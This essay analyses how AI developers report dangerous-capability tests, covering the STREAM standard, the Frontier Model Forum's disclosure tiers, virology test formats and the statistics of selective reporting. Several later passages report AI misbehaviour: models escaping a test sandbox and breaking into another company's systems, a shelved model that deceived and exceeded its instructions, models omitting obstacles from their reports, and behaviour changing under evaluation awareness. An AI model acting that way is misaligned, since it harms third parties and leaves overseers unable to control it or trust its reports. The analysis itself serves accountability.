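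Human scores can change how a model's results look. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it was somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. McCaslin and colleagues had warned that comparing models only with other models can hide how capable they have become, because each may look like a small improvement on the last.

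One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts, however, because they took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the chart's caption, as their own standard requires.

The grades have other limits. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so none was trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some companies had released no report on their leading model, or one with too little about biology to grade, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

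The graders had also helped to write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. The main text of their paper does not report how often they initially agreed with each other, although STREAM requires developers that use human graders to report this. Sending the grades to the companies was a good safeguard against plain mistakes, such as an overlooked footnote, but it could not show whether a score of 11 out of 20 is meaningful. Counting criteria gives the same weight to a missing confidence interval as to a missing forecast of how good the model will be in six months, although the interval matters much more for judging a test result.

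STREAM covers only benchmarks, so the comparison left out Anthropic's weapon-planning trial. The standard is also limited to chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. Cyber tests have similar details to report. For example, one entry in the Future of Life Institute's table of company disclosures, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists 23 private hacking challenges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and the tools available to the model.

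### One virology test in two formats

In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that the newer model was no better at solving laboratory problems. When SecureBio later tested both models in a different format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI had used the single-select format, in which the model picks the one correct answer. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format, in which the model has to find every correct statement. OpenAI later used this format for Astra. On a question with five options, a random guess has a 1 in 5 chance of being right in the single-select format, but only a 1 in 31 chance of matching the right combination in the multiple-response format.

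The multiple-response format can also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 84% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability

$$0.84^6 \approx 0.35$$

A model that judges about 87% of the statements correctly gets the whole question right 43% of the time. A three-point improvement per statement has therefore raised the score by eight points. In the single-select format, a model often needs to recognise only one true statement, and may do so without knowing much about the others.

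Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-select version may have reached its saturation point, where better models no longer get better scores. This is plausible but their figures don't prove it. For two models with scores $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ on $n$ questions, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)+\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

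OpenAI later gave Astra 322 of these questions. If both earlier comparisons used about that many, the difference was 0 ± 8 points in the single-select format and 9 ± 8 points in the multiple-response format. A real improvement of five points in each format would fit both results. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same questions, so comparing the results question by question would probably give narrower intervals.

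OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio may have prompted the models differently. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, because it would mean that better models still couldn't answer about two fifths of the questions. A later model scoring well above 59% on the same single-select questions would rule out such a ceiling.

The example is still a good argument for fuller reporting, because someone who saw only the two scores of 59% could have concluded that a new generation of models had made no progress in this area. It is a weaker criticism of OpenAI, which did name the format it used. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have told readers that its own method was different. But OpenAI could have warned them that the format was easy and might hide differences. It gave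 a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

### What all three reports left out

Seven of the criteria went completely unmet in all three reports. Reed and colleagues discuss three of these in the text: sample questions, a detailed account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. They leave the other four to a chart and supplementary files.

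The missing sample question matters most for a private test, because readers cannot otherwise find out what it involves. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private set of 33 questions, credited to Deloitte, about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". This description could equally fit a quiz on published history, where a high score would mean little, or a test of planning, where it could be alarming. With so few questions, the score would also be imprecise.

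Anthropic had good reasons to keep such questions private. The questions might help an attacker, and published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which makes a test useless. But Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single question poses much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test, and that a developer can black out the dangerous parts. OpenAI did this in its GPT-4 trial.

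McCaslin and colleagues made up an example to show how much readers can still learn from a heavily redacted question. They removed the pathogen, the modification and nearly all of the answer, but readers can still see that the question calls for a step-by-step laboratory protocol and that a good answer runs to more than a thousand words. The example also includes a note placing the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know that the developer hasn't picked an unusually easy or hard one.

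Elicitation is harder to describe in a sentence or two. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which tools, supporting software and better prompting each raised a model's scores enough to rival those of a much larger model. OpenAI's o3 report acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do, but a lower bound is useful only to readers who know how hard the testers tried. The model's true ability could be far above its score if they gave it one attempt and no tools, though the gap is probably smaller if they spent weeks trying to improve its performance.

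The three reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for readers to judge the effort. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies withhold details because they worry about helping attackers or consider their methods commercially valuable. They suggest that companies publish what is safe and show the rest to an outside body. OpenAI's own guidance on third-party evaluations recommends reporting the tools, budget, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible test of the claimed ability. Most of these are numbers, and none would give much help to someone trying to make a weapon.

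When explaining their conclusions, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI told readers which combination of results would have led to a different decision. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally. If a model exceeds the danger threshold on two of five tests, the company may say, perhaps rightly, that it relied mainly on the other three. Readers can't tell whether it would have said the same about any three reassuring results.

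*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an outside critique, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. If so, listing thresholds would not be enough, and the reports would also need to explain the reasoning behind them.

Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They would settle for a public, preregistered list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, rather than a binding formula. Developers could still change their minds afterwards, but they would have to explain any departure from the list, and outsiders could judge the explanation. This seems a reasonable compromise while the tests are so uncertain. For GPT-6 Astra, which exceeded three of its four biological cut-offs, such a list could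 have shown whether exceeding three was enough on its own to suggest a substantially higher risk.

### Reporting in 2026

It is hard to tell how many developers have adopted STREAM, since a company can follow most of the standard without mentioning it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and urged others to repeat the comparison as new models came out. The Astra system card partly supports that impression, since it gives question counts and the sizes of most of the expert groups, and OpenAI used the harder virology format.

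Other 2026 reports still have similar gaps. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's September system card could not say exactly how many experts its conclusion about biological weapons had depended on. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis found signs in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests that the model thought it was in a test and that this affected what it did, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A November blog post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), criticised Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. These were tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, so they don't show how well Anthropic reports capability tests. But one of STREAM's criteria covers the same problem by requiring results under important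 alternative conditions, or a statement that the developer did not test any.

STREAM's rule that everything must be in one document may also need revision, because Anthropic now publishes risk reports alongside its system cards. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and on what the company redacts. Someone grading only the system card would have to ignore that report.

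Grading reports by hand takes a lot of time, and it took three people to grade these three. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a largely automatic alternative. The system collects published results and benchmark descriptions, matches different names for the same model or test, and shows readers which information is missing, but it does not give grades. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

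Evaluation Cards would have made the virology problem easier to spot. Besides the model and benchmark names, the system records which part of the benchmark each score comes from and how the testers calculated it, so o3's 59% and 44% should appear as different measurements. It also flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5% across set-ups or organisations, and lists the settings that differ.

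The results suggest that the three companies' omissions were typical. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

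Some of this may come from how the system collects its data. It draws partly on public leaderboards, which may omit settings that a developer published elsewhere, and it mostly covers general abilities, not dangerous ones. Reuel and colleagues include a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for every benchmark. Someone may still have preregistered a test, but readers can't make much use of a preregistration they can't find.

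They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Organisations may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, so this rate may not hold for results reported by only one party. It is still high enough to justify some caution about a single company's score on a private test.

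Once a company treats a model as dangerous and adds safeguards, readers also need to know whether the safeguards work. Under STREAM, a developer states which safeguards were active during a test and how hard it tried to get around them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes much fuller reporting. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, give separate results for each kind of biological risk, and report how easily someone could bypass the safeguards and what the model could do once they were bypassed.

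Under the proposal, companies would also report false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block. Without this figure, a company could get a perfect safety score by blocking every question about biology, which would make its model useless to biologists. The proposal also calls for separate results for each major version of a product, because a company may offer the same model to the public with strict safeguards and to approved researchers with looser ones. A single score would describe only one version, or neither. The proposal acknowledges that today's tests mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and neglect others, such as checks on who can use it and monitoring after release.

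Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests, mainly safety evaluations. Anthropic defines these as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to specific capabilities. One example is a question about the right dose of a drug, where the user means no harm but a bad answer could cause it.

The difference affects how testers should count refusals. Refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous is a success in a propensity test, but it may count as dangerous knowledge in a capability test, as it did for Astra. A model that refused every question could therefore get the best possible score on the first test and the most worrying score on the second.

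## The industry's reporting tiers and the reasons for withholding data

The AI companies' own proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), came out five months before STREAM. It starts from what might be dangerous to publish rather than, as STREAM does, from what readers need to judge a test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* reflects discussions among the Forum's member companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and sorts 18 kinds of information from biological tests by who should see them.

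The Forum's precautionary rule is that information should reach a wider audience only if there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An attention hazard is the risk of giving someone the idea of misusing AI in a particular way, even if every fact they would need is already public.

### Who may see what

An asterisk marks information that may move to a different tier depending on the test's results.

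| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, outline of the methods, participants' background, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and intermediaries | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, techniques for improving the model's performance\* |
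| Private | The developer and others responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data that improves a model's biology scores, private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack, with what weapon, and how AI would help them.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends fairly detailed disclosure in parts of the public tier. It wants public reports to include an example question with the hazardous parts blacked out, and to describe the participants' expertise in biology and experience with AI. It also wants them to give the human baseline or the participants' performance, and thinks that doing so would probably not increase the risk.

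The Forum wants to keep the detailed methods of uplift trials private or within trusted networks, so the public would learn less about these trials. A year earlier, OpenAI had published far more about its GPT-4 trial. It explained the scoring and time limits, and printed one task that included the virus's name, the kind of detail the Forum suggests removing. Anthropic's one-page account of its weapon-planning trial is closer to what the Forum recommends.

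Developers may share information about a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. They may tell trusted networks sooner that a weakness exists, as long as they don't identify the model or the method.

Ten days after publishing the tiers, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement. The subjects covered by the agreement include dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. A company's evidence can therefore reach its competitors without reaching independent researchers. The Forum expected to update the tiers regularly, but in September 2026 its *Publications* page still listed only the preliminary version.

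### Sample sizes, raw scores and rubrics

The Forum does not mention the number of participants, confidence intervals, individual scores or grading rubrics. The number of participants arguably belongs in the public tier, because the Forum asks for a discussion of statistical power (a study's chance of detecting a real effect), which readers can't judge without that number. For benchmarks, the Forum asks only whether the test has one question or a series.

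Individual scores could count as findings, which are public, or as detailed analysis, which is not. A rubric fits best under detailed methods or private datasets. A company could publish or withhold almost any of these and still say it followed the Forum's recommendations.

The Frontier Model Forum also reserves the "risk interpretation of evaluation results" for trusted networks, which would let companies leave out the explanation critics most want. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objects that OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion, even though o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests.

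A full explanation might be dangerous if it described each step that novices still couldn't complete. But a company could safely say that a rise of 30 percentage points in novices' success rate would have changed its conclusion.

### When a bad result reduces what the public sees

Eight of the 18 kinds of information have an asterisk, meaning that a report should sometimes leave them out. For example, a report should normally name the model, but not if the test found an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the model's overall risk level. The Forum also notes that some experts want more transparency when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

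This asymmetry makes some sense, because a company that already treats its model as dangerous has less to prove about what the model can do than one that claims its model is safe.

But making disclosure depend on the result distorts the public record. Suppose half of all results are worrying, and companies publish full details of 90% of the reassuring results and 20% of the worrying ones. About 82% of the fully reported results would then be reassuring. Attackers could also infer that a result with missing details was probably worrying, because about 89% of such results would be.

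A company can largely avoid both problems by deciding before the test which details it will publish, and making exceptions only for specific dangers such as a flaw it hasn't yet fixed. The number of participants would then appear in the report whatever the result.

### Hazardous information and unwanted attention

The information hazard is the best-documented reason for withholding data. OpenAI explicitly gave this reason for keeping its tasks and rubrics secret, and government bodies accept it too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) posted on its website for an international network of public AI-testing bodies, recommends withholding questions and answers about weapons, as well as methods for getting around safeguards. Evaluators would instead describe how they made and checked the dataset, and perhaps add some artificial examples.

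ISED wants evaluators to publish as much as possible and decide deliberately what to withhold, while the Forum wants confidence that information is safe before it becomes public. These opposite defaults matter most for details that neither policy mentions.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for transcripts, because a transcript from a trial with safeguards removed may contain working instructions and the model's corrections of a novice's mistakes. The companies that sell the models are not the only ones to withhold transcripts. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which argues for more openness, notes that an evaluation team left them out of its account of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude.

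The harm a transcript could do depends partly on what is already available. OpenAI learned from participants' search histories that step-by-step protocols were easier to find than it had expected, even for quite dangerous pandemic agents. This weakens the case for withholding text that only repeats published papers. But a transcript that gathers scattered facts could still save an attacker a lot of work.

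A participant count or a confidence interval contains no biology. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues flagged the parts of STREAM most likely to be sensitive, and did not flag the number of questions, the number of runs or the measures of uncertainty. If a company has already published a benchmark score $\hat p$, adding the simple margin of error $m$ tells readers only roughly how many questions there were:

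$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m^2}$$

A score of 70% with a margin of error of 15.6 points implies a test of about 33 questions. Knowing the number of questions seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Attention hazards are another documented concern, though the Frontier Model Forum cites no case in which a published evaluation gave an attacker an idea. The concern is most convincing when a threat model describes an overlooked method of attack, or when a report identifies a model as both unusually helpful and poorly protected. It is less convincing once a company has announced that it treats a model as High for biology, because anyone looking for a capable model already knows of one.

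### Keeping test questions out of training data

ISED calls the leakage of published questions into training data a well-established problem, and warns that developers can also use the questions to generate similar ones for training. It therefore argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

This is a good reason to withhold the questions, the answers and any transcripts that quote them. It doesn't apply to a file showing that a model got question 1 right and question 2 wrong, because a later model could learn nothing useful from it. The problem is well documented, but Reed and colleagues are guessing at the companies' motives when they suggest it as a reason for the missing example questions in the three 2025 reports.

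Companies that worry about contamination could also report whether they have checked for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Contracts, trade secrets and lawsuits

Little is publicly known about developers' contracts with the organisations that supply tests. These contracts could well forbid developers from publishing the questions, since the Frontier Model Forum treats custom-made benchmarks as proprietary and a supplier may want to sell the same questions to several companies. But the contracts evidently don't always forbid publishing the number of questions, because OpenAI published it for SecureBio's virology test and Anthropic did for Deloitte's weapons test.

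A company barred by contract from disclosing something can at least say so. Wan and colleagues generally gave credit to companies that were clear about the obligation.

Developers themselves cite commercial secrecy as a reason for withholding data. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes even the information the company may share with governments subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers keep much of what they know private, including results of internal evaluations, and that some of this information is proprietary.

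Some of these secrets are much more valuable than others. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists model weights first. These are the learned numbers that make up a model, and they can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, but checking a score doesn't require access to them.

The case for protecting elicitation techniques is stronger. They might help a competitor improve its product, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. Reed and colleagues could only infer that such concerns explained the gaps in the 2025 reports. Many experts in the Frontier Model Forum's discussions wanted these techniques to be public, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that developers might still publish general facts, such as whether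 the model had tools, and how many hours they spent on elicitation.

AI companies often withhold their test methods even when the subject isn't hazardous. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Many of these tests measure ordinary skills like mathematics and programming, so fear of helping a bioweapons attacker can't explain most of the missing information.

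Outsiders infer that legal exposure is one reason developers withhold results. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits from people the model harms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also lists legal and reputational risks among the possible downsides of publishing findings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that show their safeguards are inadequate.

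In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw parallels with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and argue that AI companies may have incentives to conceal or distort information about risks. Their argument shows that a motive could exist, but not that any particular company has acted on it. Few companies would admit to such a motive, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence against one.

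A company could leave out a sample size for fear of embarrassment, because a very small sample may undermine a reassuring headline. Carelessness could also explain the omission, but an information hazard could not. Researchers could try to distinguish embarrassment from carelessness by checking whether companies omit sample sizes more often when their results are reassuring. If the omissions were equally common for worrying results, carelessness would be the more likely explanation.

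### Short deadlines and weak incentives

McCaslin and colleagues cite press reports that some past releases left only hours or days to consider the test results. A deadline like this can explain a small trial, a missing human baseline or the lack of a second grader. OpenAI named time as one of the limits on the size of its GPT-4 trial.

A release deadline is a weak reason for leaving out the number of questions, because staff need that number to calculate the percentage score. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their reporting standard and found that many of the criteria needed only a few sentences. A company can also update its report after the release, so the launch schedule probably doesn't explain a sample size that is still missing six months later.

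*On closed-door AI safety research* lists similar possible reasons why companies keep safety research internal, including the time and effort of publishing, hazardous information and bad publicity. These suggestions also come from outsiders and concern safety research in general.

Companies also had little external pressure to report more. When the three model reports came out in spring 2025, developers had no widely used standard for describing dangerous-capability tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that some of the missing details may not have seemed important to the companies at the time. Laws in Europe and California have since begun to increase the pressure to report.

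The differences between companies suggest that many omissions are a choice. In Wan and colleagues' transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

IBM was also the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. IBM is an imperfect example for the leading developers, though, because its model was small and cost about $10 million to build. Publishing everything about tests of a much more capable model could be more dangerous.

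It is fairer to compare companies whose models pose similar risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left different details out of their virology results, and each could probably have published what the others did without creating a new hazard. Wan and colleagues similarly point out that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold other information, yet both published enough about how they protect their model weights to earn credit for it.

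### When harmless details add up

The developers' best argument for withholding data is that harmless details can become dangerous when combined. ISED advises evaluators to analyse what someone could infer from the information they share, as well as what it contains. A participant's education, the stage of weapon-making they worked on and their score may each reveal little, but together they can show where a model gives a novice the most help.

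OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had brought students up to the experts' baseline on two of five tasks, magnification and formulation, though the differences were not statistically significant. With a much more capable model, an attacker could use a similar task-by-task breakdown to decide which stages to attempt with AI and which still require a human expert. Weak scores would also help the attacker judge when not to trust the model's advice. A list of the questions that a model refused could help someone find requests that get past its safeguards.

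A combination of personal details can also identify a participant. In a group of nine, someone's age, degree and employer may be enough, and few people would want the public to know that they had spent two days planning a biological attack for a company's evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues allow reports to omit details that could identify individual graders, and participants deserve the same protection.

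The table applies these concerns to particular items.

| Item | Where the Forum puts it | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants or questions | Not mentioned | No convincing hazard |
| Confidence interval | Not mentioned | No convincing hazard |
| Each participant's group and total score | Not mentioned | Privacy, if the file includes personal details |
| Grade for each question, without its text or topic | Not mentioned | Someone who has the test might be able to match the grades to the questions |
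| Scores for each stage of weapon-making | Public or trusted networks, depending on the detail | They show where the model helps most |
| Hours spent on elicitation | Possibly public | Little reason |
| Detailed elicitation techniques | Trusted networks or private | They could help attackers and competitors |
| Rubric for a hazardous task | Not mentioned | It contains much of the answer |
| Transcripts | Not mentioned | They may contain instructions and test questions |

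The reply is a good argument against publishing detailed breakdowns by topic, but a much weaker one against publishing unlabeled numbers. A developer could remove the topics, shuffle the questions and leave out personal details. For a test like TroubleshootingBench, it could also give each protocol an arbitrary number so that statisticians could still account for related questions.

Developers could still object that they can't foresee every combination, especially as AI gets better at piecing clues together. This is a good reason to have someone check all the data together before publication, but not to withhold everything. A company that fears a particular combination could use the independent confirmation that STREAM accepts. The Forum allows similar private sharing but doesn't ask anyone to tell the public that it happened.

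## Models released without reports and tests without published results

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers and the STREAM standard concern what goes into a report, but companies publish some results late or not at all. A company may release a model without a report, or publish the report weeks after people have started using the model. It may leave one test out of an otherwise full report. Companies also usually write reports only for the models they release, so a company that tests a model and decides not to release it may publish nothing.

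### Absent and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had some grounds for this, since two days later it released the stronger o3 with a report that included biological tests. In May it also published GPT-4.1's scores from its standard safety tests on a new web page. Those tests covered harmful requests and made-up facts, among other things, but not biological or cyber capabilities, so readers had to accept OpenAI's judgment that the model was too weak to need dangerous-capability results.

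The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 in 2026 covered the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer. More computation often raises scores, so the card probably left out results for the more capable version.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, on April 16. It called the first release experimental, said it had already tested the model for safety, and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. But that label describes Google's plans for the product and makes little difference to someone who wants to misuse the model.

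xAI took six weeks. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published a model card dated August 20. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. People outside therefore knew that results existed but not what they were. xAI does not seem to have explained the delay.

Late publication is less serious when the testing was done before the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its findings on December 2. The public waited 15 days after the release, but OpenAI had the results in time to fix a problem. If a late report gives no testing dates, readers can't tell whether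 the company looked for dangers before the release or only afterwards.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also told the *Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which ones, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

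Neither account gives a score, a number of attempts or a description of either test. OpenAI was much more precise about the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose results were better. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model did this in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope. If it took the same test, the public cannot tell whether it scored 1% or 40%.

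These were tests of alignment. OpenAI presumably tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities too, since its predecessor had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but neither Ray nor Kanchwala mentions any results.

The gap exists because OpenAI does not publish reports on models it keeps internal, whatever their test results. It describes its online collection as covering system cards for "deployed AI systems". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published there on October 26, covers a smaller sibling, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes a section on deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's cards also describe how the company uses a model internally, but this information comes out only if the company releases the model.

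OpenAI could name two tests and give their scores in a paragraph, even for a model it keeps internal. It could fairly object to writing a full card for a model that people outside the company can't use, since a card takes a lot of work and the one for GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 70 pages. But a model can harm people who don't use it. Models broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face was not a customer for them.

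GPT-6.1 Astra's missing scores would also help people judge the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card's opening summary, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Jain had described a similar weakness in GPT-6.1 Astra. With that model's scores, readers could see whether OpenAI had largely fixed the problem or had released a model almost as bad as the one it shelved.

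Shelving a model also makes the published record look better. OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was worse than the model before it, but a chart of deception scores from the company's system cards will now leave that model out.

### A test that never took place

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without submitting it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The company did publish a system card for Mythos 5.1, but the model lacked one of the usual outside tests.

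*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the original *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar American organisations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. The announcement did not explain who had decided to leave out the British testers.

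A likely reason emerged two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic declined to comment, but Politico wrote that the company appeared to have complied so far. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the same week as Mythos 5.1, unless American officials had already finished testing that model.

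The restriction did not last long. On October 12 the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would be permanent, because Britain relies on technology it does not own. By November, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 again included findings from the institute.

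Withholding a result is different from never running the test. The institute had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, so it has no pre-release result to publish. American officials may well have tested the model without publishing their findings. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework. A rule requiring all results to be published would reveal any American findings, as well as OpenAI's scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. It could not produce a British result, because the institute would have needed a right of access before release.

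Reports should distinguish tests a company didn't run from tests it ran without publishing the results. If a report doesn't mention a test, readers can't tell whether the company skipped it or ran it and disliked the result. If the company states that it didn't run the test, readers know that nobody there has the answer.

### How a true figure can mislead

Proving that a company left a test out of a report is harder, because the best evidence would be the missing result itself. The closest public example is minor and concerns a plot, not a whole test. After publishing its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, OpenAI removed a metric-comparison plot from the part of the card on whether the model games its oversight. OpenAI said it did this "to reduce confusion" and recorded the removal in a public change log.

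A company can also select results before it writes the report. Suppose it treats 50% on a benchmark as the danger threshold and runs the test five times. The model scores 55%, 62%, 48%, 57% and 53%.

| What the company publishes | Score | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest run | 48% | The model is below the threshold |
| The average of all five runs | 55% | The model is probably above the threshold |
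| The highest run | 62% | The model is well above the threshold |

Every figure in the table is accurate, but the lowest run alone is misleading. With all five scores, a reader could also calculate a 95% interval for the average, about 49% to 61%. The interval covers only the variation between runs, and it shows that even the full data leave a little doubt.

The error from picking the lowest run is predictable. If scores follow a bell curve around a true average $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of five independent runs will on average be

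$$\mu - 1.16\,\sigma$$

With a true average of 55% and a standard deviation of 5 points, that comes to about 49%, just under the threshold. A single run has a chance $p$ of about 16% of falling below 50%. The chance that at least one of five does so is

$$1-(1-p)^5 = 1-0.84^5 \approx 0.58$$

A company that runs the test once and publishes the result would therefore make this model look safe about one time in six. If it runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score, the model would look safe more than half the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, because staff who distrust a high score may rerun the test until they get a lower one that looks more plausible.

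Publishing the highest score is sometimes reasonable because an attacker can also try several prompts. The best of five attempts may be a fair estimate of what the model could do for a persistent person. But the developer has to label the score as the best of five, or readers will mistake it for a typical result or compare it with another company's average.

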